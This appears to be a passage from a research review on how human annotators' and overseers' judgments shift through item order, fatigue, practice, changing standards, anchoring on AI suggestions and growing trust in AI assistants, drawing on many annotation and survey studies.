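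Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut in their own experiment by always asking both questions. They had 917 people label 3,000 tweets in five versions of the task. The share of hate-speech labels was 29.6 percent when that question came first for each tweet and 28.2 percent when it came second. The share of offensive labels barely changed, at 58.5 percent when that question came first and 58.8 percent when it came second. They report the 1.4-point difference for hate speech as clearly significant, but it is only about twice its standard error if the percentages are compared directly, as if all the answers were independent.

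Larger differences appeared when people answered one question for all their tweets before starting on the other. They called 59.0 percent of tweets offensive when they answered the offensiveness question first and 54.4 percent when they answered it second. Question order could explain the difference, but so could time on the task, which can change how people label. They had already labelled up to 50 tweets before starting the second question.

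Question order may also affect the AI systems that learn from the labels. Kern and colleagues trained small language models on the labels from each version of the task and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on hateful and non-hateful tweets. It was 68.1 percent when annotators had always answered the hate-speech question second, and 70.4 percent when annotators had answered it first.

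The largest difference in this research came from the order of the tweets. In the 2022 study, 1,007 annotators labelled 20 tweets each. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51 percent of the time after less hateful tweets and 33 percent of the time after more hateful ones, which is consistent with a contrast effect. They present this as "some evidence" among preliminary results, and Beck still calls it initial evidence in his 2025 dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*.

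An 18-point difference is large compared with the other sources of disagreement in the study. If equal numbers of labels came from each order, the order accounts for about 3 percent of the variance in labels for the middling tweets, which is about the same share that Eckman and colleagues attribute to differences between annotators across the dataset.

Beck points out a practical difficulty with active learning, in which the model being trained selects the items people label next. This saves labelling effort, but it also determines what each annotator has just seen.

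Recent annotation work adds more testimony from annotators than measurement. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators rated 1,000 texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Two of them rated 250 of the texts again four months later. In an interview afterwards, one said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have.

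This is a self-report, and people aren't always right about what influenced them. It also doesn't settle the mechanism, since looking for signs of objectivity after a subjective run could reflect either contrast or an expectation that the run was about to end. The repeat ratings differed considerably from the originals, but they can't confirm that order had an influence. Gailit and colleagues had chosen most of the 250 texts because the annotators disagreed sharply about them the first time, so many of the original scores were already unusual.

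The information needed to check such reports is often missing. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) used more than 205,000 labels from four datasets to study why people disagree about harmful language. Their models don't account for the order of items, and none of the datasets records which batch an item belonged to, so any effect of order on those labels will look like ordinary disagreement between people.

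### Where the effects are large

The measurements use different units, but most can be expressed as the size of the shift in a yes-or-no judgment. In the table, the figures for event ordering, entailment and translation are converted from published coefficients and gaps, assuming an item that could go either way. The others are observed differences in percentages.

| Task | What changed | Effect on the judgment |
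|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in middling tweets (Eckman and colleagues) | More hateful rather than less hateful tweets came first | 18 points fewer "hate speech" labels |
| Which event happened first (Mathur and colleagues) | The previous label was "true" rather than "false" | 14 points fewer "true" labels |
| Translation quality, one worker (Mathur and colleagues) | The previous score was high rather than low | 7 points more scores above the average |
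| Textual entailment (Mathur and colleagues) | The previous label was "true" rather than "false" | 4 points fewer "true" labels |
| Hate speech, both questions always asked (Kern and colleagues) | The offensiveness question came first | 1.4 points fewer "hate speech" labels |

The uncertainty of the particular item is a better guide to the size of the effect than the subjectivity of the task. The 18-point gap is for tweets in the middle of the range, and the same event-ordering coefficient that moves an uncertain item by 14 points hardly moves a clear one. Survey research gives some support to the idea that more subjective tasks show larger effects, but event ordering has right answers and shows one of the largest effects, while emotion ratings are highly subjective and show no reliable effect. Recent items also seem to matter more when they are extreme or one-sided, as with the runs of more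 hateful tweets and the longer streaks in Chen and colleagues' data.

In all the annotation studies, people judged short texts, none of which came from an AI system trying to win their approval. The professional decisions are closer to oversight in their stakes but not in their subject matter. Still, there is little reason to ask human overseers about cases that everyone finds clear. If overseers mostly see uncertain cases, the effects on uncertain items are a better guide to how they will judge than an average over a whole dataset.

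## How judgments drift over a session and across sessions

The influence of the previous item usually fades within a few items, but other changes build up slowly and last longer. After forty answers, a reviewer may have learned the task, grown tired of it, or come to expect more of a passing answer, and some of that change may last until the next morning. Practice, fatigue and changed standards are easy to confuse because each can make judgments shift steadily from earlier items to later ones, but practice makes later judgments more trustworthy and fatigue makes them less so.

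### One trend, three causes

Suppose 30 percent of the employment-law answers are faulty. At the start of a session, the reviewer flags 80 percent of the faulty answers and 20 percent of the sound ones, which is 38 percent of all answers. By the end, the flag rate has fallen to 32 percent. The table gives three possible explanations, with invented figures.

| The reviewer | Faulty answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | All answers flagged | Correct verdicts |
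|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 38% | 80% |
| Is tired and misses faults | 60% | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Has improved with practice | 88% | 8% | 32% | 91% |
| Wants more evidence before flagging | 74% | 14% | 32% | 82% |

The flag rate falls six points in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. In the last row, the reviewer tells good answers from bad about as well as before but is more lenient about what counts as a fault. The share of correct verdicts rises a little only because most of the answers are sound. If most were faulty, the same change would lower it.

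We need items with known right answers to tell the rows apart, and many annotation tasks have no such items. A flat trend doesn't prove that judgments are stable, because the effects of practice and fatigue can cancel out.

### Fewer labels later in the batch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for a trend in the hate-speech data that Kern and colleagues had collected. The data contain 44,550 annotations of 3,000 tweets by 908 people, each of whom worked through a batch of up to 50 tweets in one of the five versions of the task. Beck and colleagues fitted a straight line to each kind of label:

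Pr[label] = a + b × position

The estimated probability of a tweet being labelled "hate speech" fell by 0.00057 with each successive position in the batch, and the probability of it being labelled "offensive" fell by 0.00090. The fiftieth tweet was therefore an estimated 2.8 percentage points or so less likely to be labelled hateful than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

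Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom was the main cause. If earlier tweets or questions had shaped how people saw later ones, the trend should have differed between the five versions in some understandable way, and it didn't. The slope was negative for both labels in every version, though significant in only five of the ten cases. All five versions required people to judge 50 tweets. One version halved the number of screens by putting both questions on a single screen, and its trend was about as steep as the others. Beck and colleagues conclude that the number of tweets probably matters more than the number of screens. The result is also evidence against the simplest fatigue explanation, that people tire of clicking.

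The most serious limitation, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge, is that each batch had a single random order, and all fifteen people who labelled the batch saw it. Each tweet always had the same position, so no analysis of these data can fully separate the effect of position from the effect of the tweets themselves. The slope hardly changed when they controlled for the annotator, the batch or the version of the task, but none of those controls solves this problem.

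The agreement rates that Kern and colleagues report suggest that differences between tweets account for perhaps 30 percent of the variation in hate-speech labels and 45 percent in offensive-language labels. If so, by a rough calculation, shuffling 3,000 tweets once would typically produce a chance difference between the first and last positions of about 1.5 points for hate speech and 2 points for offensive language, in either direction. The measured drops are about twice that size. The published standard errors, which come to less than one point over the whole batch, omit this chance difference because they treat all the labels as independent. The five versions all used the same orders, so their results can't be used to confirm one another.

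A downward drift is still the best single guess. But these tweets have no agreed right answers, so a falling rate could also mean that people over-applied the definitions at first. Beck and colleagues say they can't use their data to distinguish learning from burden or to tell what happens after 50 tweets. If the decline continued in a straight line, it would reach about 11 points for hate speech after 200 tweets, but the data don't support extrapolating that far.

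Kern and colleagues had also suspected fatigue. Their models predicted offensive-language labels less well when annotators gave those labels in a second pass through the tweets. But the hate-speech labels showed no such pattern, and fatigue alone should have affected both.

### When the order of cases imitates fatigue

The best-known study of tired judges has a similar weakness. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Prisoners won about 65 percent of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after the break. The researchers proposed that repeated decisions wear judges down, so they fall back on the easy option of refusing.

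Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) replied that the order of the cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who won far less often, usually came last in their group. Even a board that never tired would therefore have seemed to grow harsher as each break approached. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

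Glöckner (2016) showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the decline. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so if a judge can roughly foresee how long a case will take and avoids starting a long one just before lunch, the last cases before the break will mostly be refusals. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. Planning would also explain the return to 65 percent after a meal, which looks like the strongest evidence for fatigue, because the judge takes up the postponed cases after the break.

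The parole judges may still have tired, but a steep decline followed by recovery isn't enough to show it when someone chooses the order of the cases or the time of the break. Reviewers of AI outputs often choose both. A reviewer who does the easy items first and leaves the long, doubtful ones for later will produce a trend even if their standards stay the same.

A change in who is annotating can look like drift in judgment, as can a change in the cases. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, annotators who joined later passed fewer quality checks in training and took longer. Measured quality would therefore have declined over time even if no individual had got worse. The researchers could not explain the difference, and afterwards recruited everyone at once.

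### Less effort, and learning to avoid work

Survey researchers call it satisficing when people settle on a good enough answer instead of weighing all the options. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, tested whether people do this more late in a web survey. They varied the positions of the questions, so position was not always tied to content as it was for the tweets. People answered later questions faster, wrote shorter answers to open questions, and gave more uniform answers to grids of similar items. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note that people in this study also left more of the later questions unanswered.

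Faster answers could come from practice. Shorter and more uniform answers are better evidence of reduced effort, because someone who has become good at a survey has no obvious reason to give every item the same reply. *Effects of questionnaire length* (Sandelin, 2022) cites several studies that found larger measurement errors in questions placed near the end. Beck notes that annotation researchers have hardly studied straightlining (repeatedly choosing the same option) or implausibly fast answering, both familiar problems in surveys.

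People can also learn which answers lead to more work. Surveys often ask filter questions, such as whether someone bought a coat last month, and follow up a "yes" with questions about the price and the shop. Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) compared surveys that asked the follow-ups straight after each "yes" with surveys that asked all the filter questions first. People said "yes" less often when the follow-ups came straight away. The gap grew as people answered more filter questions, and it was larger when the follow-ups were harder.

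That pattern suggests learning, but it doesn't show which version of the survey gets truthful answers. To find out, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared answers in a telephone survey with administrative records. They found strong support for motivated misreporting, in which people give false answers to shorten the interview, though it did not happen every time.

This mechanism can't explain the trend in the tweet labels, because Kern and colleagues always asked both questions and no answer saved any work. It is a likely problem in oversight, though. A reviewer who passes an answer can usually move on, while one who flags it has to explain the fault, and reviewers learn about this extra work from their first few flags. Beck reports that people checking labels presented as AI-generated were less likely to correct them when reporting an error meant supplying the right value. That result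 shows an effect of the extra work, but not that people learned to avoid it over time. If they do learn this, rest will not help, because a rested reviewer still remembers the extra work.

### Stable averages and unstable people

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence against general fatigue. It analysed nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, some of whom repeated the same task for weeks or months. The quality of each worker's output was extremely stable, and the first five tasks were enough to predict a worker's long-term quality. In a separate experiment, the researchers raised and lowered the quality required for acceptance. Workers above the threshold carried on as before, and those below it tended to leave.

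The workers could stop when they liked, so this evidence is only about people who chose to continue. A company's few qualified experts have less freedom to stop when tired if they are asked to review AI outputs all day. Quality is also a coarse measure, because a worker can stay equally accurate on clear cases while becoming stricter or more lenient about borderline ones.

A stable average can also hide large changes in a few people. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined records from 2,571 crowd workers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck". Overall accuracy was 94.9 percent, but the accuracy of 18 workers fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. Nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so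 the images did not cause the declines.

Eighteen people make up only 0.7 percent of the group, and a search through thousands of records will turn up some declines by chance. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95 percent, though, we would expect only one or two declines of that size. Less accurate workers vary more, so chance may explain a few others. The individual records look quite different from one another:

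- One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply.
- Another fell to about 15 percent accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered completely.
- A third improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, and declined in the second half before partly recovering.

A straight line fitted to the average would show none of this. The omission hardly matters with thousands of workers, but a specialised oversight task may depend on three or four people, and one bad hour could affect a large share of the judgments.

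Experts' judgments also drift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7 percent in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. They also describe an analysis of 117,402 radiology reports by trainee doctors. The similarity between a trainee's draft and the version a senior doctor approved generally fell during the working day but rose temporarily around midday. A lunch break is a plausible explanation for the rise, but the parole debate is a reason for caution, because hospitals don't assign cases to hours at random, and a senior doctor's editing may also change during the day.

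### Getting better at the task

People applying unfamiliar guidelines rarely do their best work on the first item. *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-expert Annotators* (Lee, Klie and Gurevych, 2022) proposes ordering items so that people learn as they work, for example from easy to hard. In a test with 40 volunteers who matched tweets about Covid-19 to common misconceptions, a simple ordering rule significantly reduced total annotation time while quality stayed high. This supports using easy-to-hard ordering to save time, but it also makes drift harder to measure because later items are harder by design.

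Having people judge the same items twice tests for drift more directly. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

The second time, the annotators were faster, averaging 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and more certain of their answers. They also rated the work as more demanding, with an average workload score of 60.6 instead of 50.8. Skill and strain seem to have increased together, so a study that measured only speed, or only how tired people felt, would have missed one of the two changes.

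The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average the annotators kept only 65 percent of a technique's original labels. They kept just 41 percent of the "liking" labels, often replacing them with the more specific "labeling". Comparing only the totals would have suggested almost perfect stability, even though about a third of the individual decisions had changed.

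It is harder to tell whether the new labels were better, because Markiewicz and colleagues had no right answers to compare them with. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gain was not significant, and it came entirely from the psychologists and communication experts. Language models given the new labels as examples were slightly better at predicting the labels in the main part of the dataset. But the same annotators had produced the main labels, so the test partly measures whether the new labels matched the group's settled habits. A question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues may also have affected the new labels.

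Some of the changed labels must be ordinary inconsistency. If a person would change 30 percent of their labels after ten minutes, learning would explain little of a 35 percent change after about three weeks. The study has no short-interval repeats to show how much of the change is inconsistency.

In a task with firm rules there may be almost no drift. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes how one expert annotated the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents were formulaic, so 64 word sequences came up again weeks or months later. The expert had no record of the earlier decisions, yet the new ones matched them more than 99 percent of the time. The expert calls this an upper bound, since repeated formulas are the easiest material to treat consistently. The expert was also correcting a parser's output, which would have helped if the parser made the same suggestion each time.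 Even so, the contrast with the influence techniques is large, and it fits the earlier distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks.

### Standards that move

A judge's understanding of a question can shift even while the judge stays alert and skilled. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* describes an experiment in which clear symptoms became rarer as the session went on. Participants began to count as mental illness some symptoms that they had earlier excluded, although the effect was small. Similarly, as an AI system improves and serious faults disappear, an overseer might start to treat trivial faults as serious, so the rate of flags would fall more slowly than the rate of faults.

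Rarity can also move the standard in the opposite direction. People usually become less ready to report a target when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that the direction can depend on whether people are told after each answer if it was right. Two oversight programmes could therefore show the same AI outputs to similar reviewers, and the reviewers' standards could still diverge because only one programme gives feedback.

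Standards can also jump between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied the spread of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, a habit they associate with AI-assisted writing. Two of them labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, in shuffled order and without knowing which papers the uses came from. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels jumped between days but was flat within each day. This fits a changed standard better than fatigue, which normally builds up during a day and lifts overnight. However, the two main batches had different mixes of older and newer papers, which could account for part of the jump.

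Changes in people's schedules also matter over longer periods. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, between March and May. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of the students gave longer runs of identical labels over time, which the researchers saw as a sign of autopilot.

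The evidence for autopilot is weak. The average length of runs of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Someone who judged every tweet independently, and used the labels in the same proportions as the final dataset, would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A modest increase in the share of neutral tweets would be enough to raise that average to the later figures.

Timing predicted agreement much better. Agreement was 98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and similar energy, and that exams later spread the students' work over more days. A simpler explanation may be that the students sat together and talked, even though the software hid their labels from one another. Three people working separately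 at their own pace would rarely reach the same tweet in the same minute, yet this happened with 901 tweets. If so, talking raised their early agreement, and the later decline shows how much they agreed when they judged independently.

Survey researchers call a change of this kind panel conditioning, which occurs when taking part in a survey changes how a person answers the next time. The US Current Population Survey, which provides the official unemployment rate, interviews each household up to eight times over sixteen months. *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2017) showed that measured unemployment is higher among households in their early interviews than among those in later ones, although the groups should be nearly identical. Experienced respondents may have learned which answers lead to more questions, or come to understand the questions differently. The households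 that keep answering may also differ from those that drop out. Comparing returning participants with newcomers in the same month at least rules out a change in the economy as the cause. An oversight team could make the same comparison by giving some of today's items to new reviewers.

### Standards that someone teaches

Sometimes the change of standard is the whole purpose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to train people to judge in the way that a learning algorithm assumes they do. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model.)

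Their participants watched pairs of short routes by a delivery vehicle in a simple game and said which they preferred. One standard, partial return, favours the route that collects more points. The other, regret, favours the route whose decisions fall less far short of the best possible play. The two can disagree. For example, a vehicle might pick up a coin while driving away from a much larger prize, and partial return would favour that route even though regret would not.

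Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret. Both groups practised with feedback before judging 50 pairs, and each followed its taught standard significantly more closely than a control group did. With ten people per group, the result is only a demonstration, but it is a clear case of state because people judging the same pair of routes gave different answers depending on their earlier training. In other experiments, the researchers displayed the scores on the screen or reworded the question. This changes the query, so it is not evidence of state.

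When participants learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new spaceship game, training in partial return still influenced their answers but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted people, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. Fatigue is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not vary it. Regret training also had less room to improve judgments, because untrained people already judged in a way close to regret.

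People who followed the standard they were taught also did not always produce better training data. In the original game, people trained on partial return conformed to it well, but the reward functions that an algorithm learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. In the new game, the regret group's answers led to better reward functions than the control group's, even though the regret group's measured conformity had not improved. Participants gave their preferences straight after the training, so the experiments did not measure how long a taught standard lasts.

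### A design that separates practice from fatigue

In most of these studies, the number of items a judge has seen and the time since the judge last rested increase together. A simple model shows why that is a problem. Let n be the number of items judged so far and k the number since the last break. Suppose each item adds P to the judge's accuracy through practice and each item since the break subtracts F through fatigue:

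accuracy = starting accuracy + P × n − F × k

Without breaks, n and k are equal, so we can estimate only the difference P − F. If learning adds 0.2 percentage points per item and fatigue subtracts 0.2, accuracy stays flat and the judge looks stateless. If a break after item 25 removes the fatigue, accuracy jumps by 25 × 0.2 = 5 points at item 26, and we can estimate the two effects separately. Real learning and fatigue won't follow straight lines, but the same reasoning applies to curves.

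The experimenter has to set the breaks, and vary their timing between judges, because judges who choose their own may stop because they are tired or, like the parole boards, because they have finished a batch of cases. Some judges should have no break, since people may improve or lose their place during a pause for reasons other than rest.

Each judge also needs the items in a separate random order, so that position doesn't depend on the item. This would remove the main weakness of the tweet data. Keeping the share of faulty items constant throughout helps too, because a change in that share can shift the judge's standard.

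Repeating items shows whether the same person would now answer differently. The repeats should come at several intervals, say after 20 items, after 100 and on another day, so that researchers don't mistake ordinary inconsistency for drift. Because people remember items, close variants are safer than exact copies, and long or striking items make poor repeats.

The repeated items should include some known to be faulty and some known to be sound, to show which row of the first table applies. If the judge catches fewer faults after a long stretch and recovers after a break, the likely cause is fatigue. If the judge catches more faults, raises fewer false alarms, and keeps the gain after a break, the likely cause is practice. If the judge flags more of both the faulty and the sound items, or fewer of both, the standard has probably changed. Borderline items with no right answer are also useful,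 because a changed standard will affect them most.

Such an experiment would need about 1,000 independent judgments on each side of the break to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point jump from an accuracy of around 80 percent. A hundred reviewers could supply them by each judging ten items before the break and ten after. Four or five specialists could not make that many judgments in a single session, so they would have to collect them over months, while their standards might still be changing.

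## Anchoring on AI suggestions and growing trust in them

People who oversee AI systems often see an AI's answer before they give their own. A program may fill in a label for them to check, or an assistant may research a claim and recommend a verdict. The suggestion can immediately bias their judgment towards it. Over many queries, they also learn how good the suggestions usually are, which changes how much the next one influences them.

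### One suggestion and many

Suppose the employment-law reviewer passes the borderline answer 60 percent of the time when working alone, and 75 percent when the screen already shows an AI verdict of "pass". This is anchoring, and a stateless model can represent it. The verdict is part of the query, so H's chance of passing the answer can depend on whether the verdict is shown.

Now suppose the reviewer, shown the same verdict on the screen, passes that answer 75 percent of the time in the first week and 90 percent in the tenth, because the assistant has usually been right in between. The probability has changed for an identical query, so the state s has to include the reviewer's trust in the assistant.

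Most experiments on AI suggestions measure only anchoring. They are still relevant to growing trust, because the influence of a single suggestion determines how much harm misplaced trust can do.

### Wrong labels that people leave in place

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The annotators saw each figure presented as an AI's suggestion and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to plant particular errors. Annotators corrected 82 percent of misspelt numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the task's rules to spot.

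These rates don't measure anchoring, because no group extracted the figures without a suggestion. Someone who misunderstands the rules might well write down the same wrong number unaided. For one table the suggestion was correct, but annotators had to know an accounting rule to see this, and only 21 percent accepted it. If people had just gone along with the AI, far more would have accepted it.

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described Google DeepMind's project on rater assistance in a 2024 post. In the project's 2025 paper, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. One group worked unassisted, and nine others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output, such as its search results, the evidence it quoted, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The main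 comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

When the AI fact-checker's verdict was wrong, unassisted raters were right 61.5 percent of the time. Since the researchers reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", most of the other 38.5 percent matched the AI's wrong verdict, though these raters never saw it. Counting how often people agree with wrong suggestions therefore overstates how much the suggestions influence them.

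But some of the influence was real. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences the AI had judged wrongly, which Jain and colleagues call over-reliance. On sentences the AI had judged correctly, the same displays raised accuracy from 71.3 percent to about 85 percent. The remaining errors on those sentences are under-reliance, in which people reject or overlook correct help. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

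Only the display with search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right (79.3 percent) without reducing it when the AI was wrong (64.0 percent). Showing two opposing AI arguments didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. That display contained twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it.

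Suggestions can also make different people's errors more alike. Beck and colleagues point out that studies often judge the quality of pre-filled labels by how well annotators agree, which can overestimate quality when everyone saw the same suggestions. Recruiting more annotators won't remove these shared errors.

### Research that strengthens the first answer

A suggestion might do less harm if judges had time to check it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed an encouraging earlier result and ran two new experiments.

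Bowman and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. This seemed to show that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it. But on a test of factual knowledge, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one, and people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

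That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting an error by the model. Its advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove that people used it, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers. But the explanation fits the results of a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. The strategy would have been useless there, and the pattern was absent.

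In their first new experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, so copying it would have scored 75 percent. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards. The odds they gave to the model's answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

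Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

In the main experiment, which gave people more time, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their estimates, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave final estimates. They knew the AI was usually, but not always, right. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to research.

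Recchia and colleagues found no benefit from those suggestions. The group that received them was right 73 percent of the time, the other group 74 percent, and GPT-4 75 percent. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer increased after people saw it and again after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Committing to an estimate beforehand, a common safeguard against anchoring, did not prevent this. Some participants took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

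However, everyone who did the research saw GPT-4's answer first. Laypeople who read about evidence law for 20 minutes may reach the wrong conclusion even without seeing an AI's answer, so the difficulty of the subject could explain part of the growing confidence. The main analyses also track confidence from one stage of a question to the next, not from the first question to the forty-eighth. They show how a belief about an AI's general reliability can affect a single judgment, but not whether that belief grew over the weeks.

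### Trust as a running estimate

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how growing trust can reverse a judgment. Suppose a judge working alone answers two-choice questions correctly 75 percent of the time. An assistant answers correctly with probability r, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the assistant is

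0.25r / [0.25r + 0.75(1 − r)]

When the two disagree, the judge should switch to the assistant's answer if r is above 0.75, the judge's own reliability, and keep their own answer if r is below it. The assistant is right in 33 percent of disagreements when r is 0.6 and in 75 percent when r is 0.9.

The judge has to learn r from experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard benchmark for how a rational person would do this. The person begins with an estimate p₀ that the assistant will be right, held as firmly as if it rested on S earlier results. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the estimate becomes

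trust = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

With p₀ = 0.6 and S = 10, an assistant that gets 18 of its first 20 answers right raises the judge's trust to 24/30, or 0.8. In a disagreement, the judge should overrule the assistant before those 20 answers and defer to it afterwards. The judge therefore gives opposite answers to the same query, each reasonable at the time. Real judges are surer of some answers than others, so they would not switch on every question at once, but they would take more of their answers from the assistant as their trust grew.

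### How trust changes in practice

Biswas and colleagues compared this benchmark with records of 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct in future. On average, the ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark.

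That average combines the 67.3 percent of trials in which the rating didn't change at all with trials in which it moved about as far as the benchmark. Biswas and colleagues caution that choosing only the ratings that moved makes people look more responsive. But people may also learn without changing their rating. If S is 10, one correct answer should raise trust from 70 to only about 73 percent, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider that far. The people who never moved it in all 30 trials do seem to have learned less. By the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21 for everyone else.

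Trust also affects what people do next. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally rose as people watched an AI perform accurately, but fell after relying on it had made their answer worse. People then made larger errors on the next item. This finding is exploratory, but a stateless model rules out such carry-over. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a study of deepfake detection, computational modelling also indicated that changes in trust influenced whether people agreed with the AI's advice.

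**Early and late errors.** The benchmark formula uses only totals, so an assistant that makes two errors in twenty answers is trusted equally whether the errors come first or last. A judge who suspects that the assistant's reliability is changing should give recent results more weight, so a late error would lower trust more than an early one. If the judge instead relies mostly on first impressions, an early error would lower trust more.

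Experiments don't settle which pattern is typical. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven. The formula with S = 10 predicts a 23-point difference in trust between the two openings. But annotators apparently got no feedback after each table, so they could learn from the wrong suggestions only by catching the errors themselves. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which seeing a system's strengths before its weaknesses increased both reliance and errors.

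Control over the advice may matter too. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. In a student experiment presented through the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI as less trustworthy when its error came late than when it came early, but followed its advice about as much. People's stated trust can therefore change without a measurable change in their judgments.

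The attitudes people bring to the task may matter more than a few early errors. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their annotators about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable views left more wrong suggestions in place and were less accurate. In the earlier notation, these annotators differed in their starting state s₁, and three screens were not enough to produce a comparable difference.

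Jain and colleagues later repeated their fact-checking experiment with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. The raters' unassisted accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than they were alone.

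Growing trust could explain this, but so could growing skill. Suppose raters adopt the AI's verdict on a fixed share w of items and otherwise rely on themselves. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time and the rater q percent, following the AI lowers the rater's accuracy by w × (q − 60) percentage points. When w is one half, the loss is 5 points for a rater who is right 70 percent of the time and 10 points for one who is right 80 percent of the time, even though both defer equally often. Weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool between the experiments. Whether trust or skill grew, an evaluation of an AI assistant with newly recruited raters may not predict its effect on the same raters a few months later.

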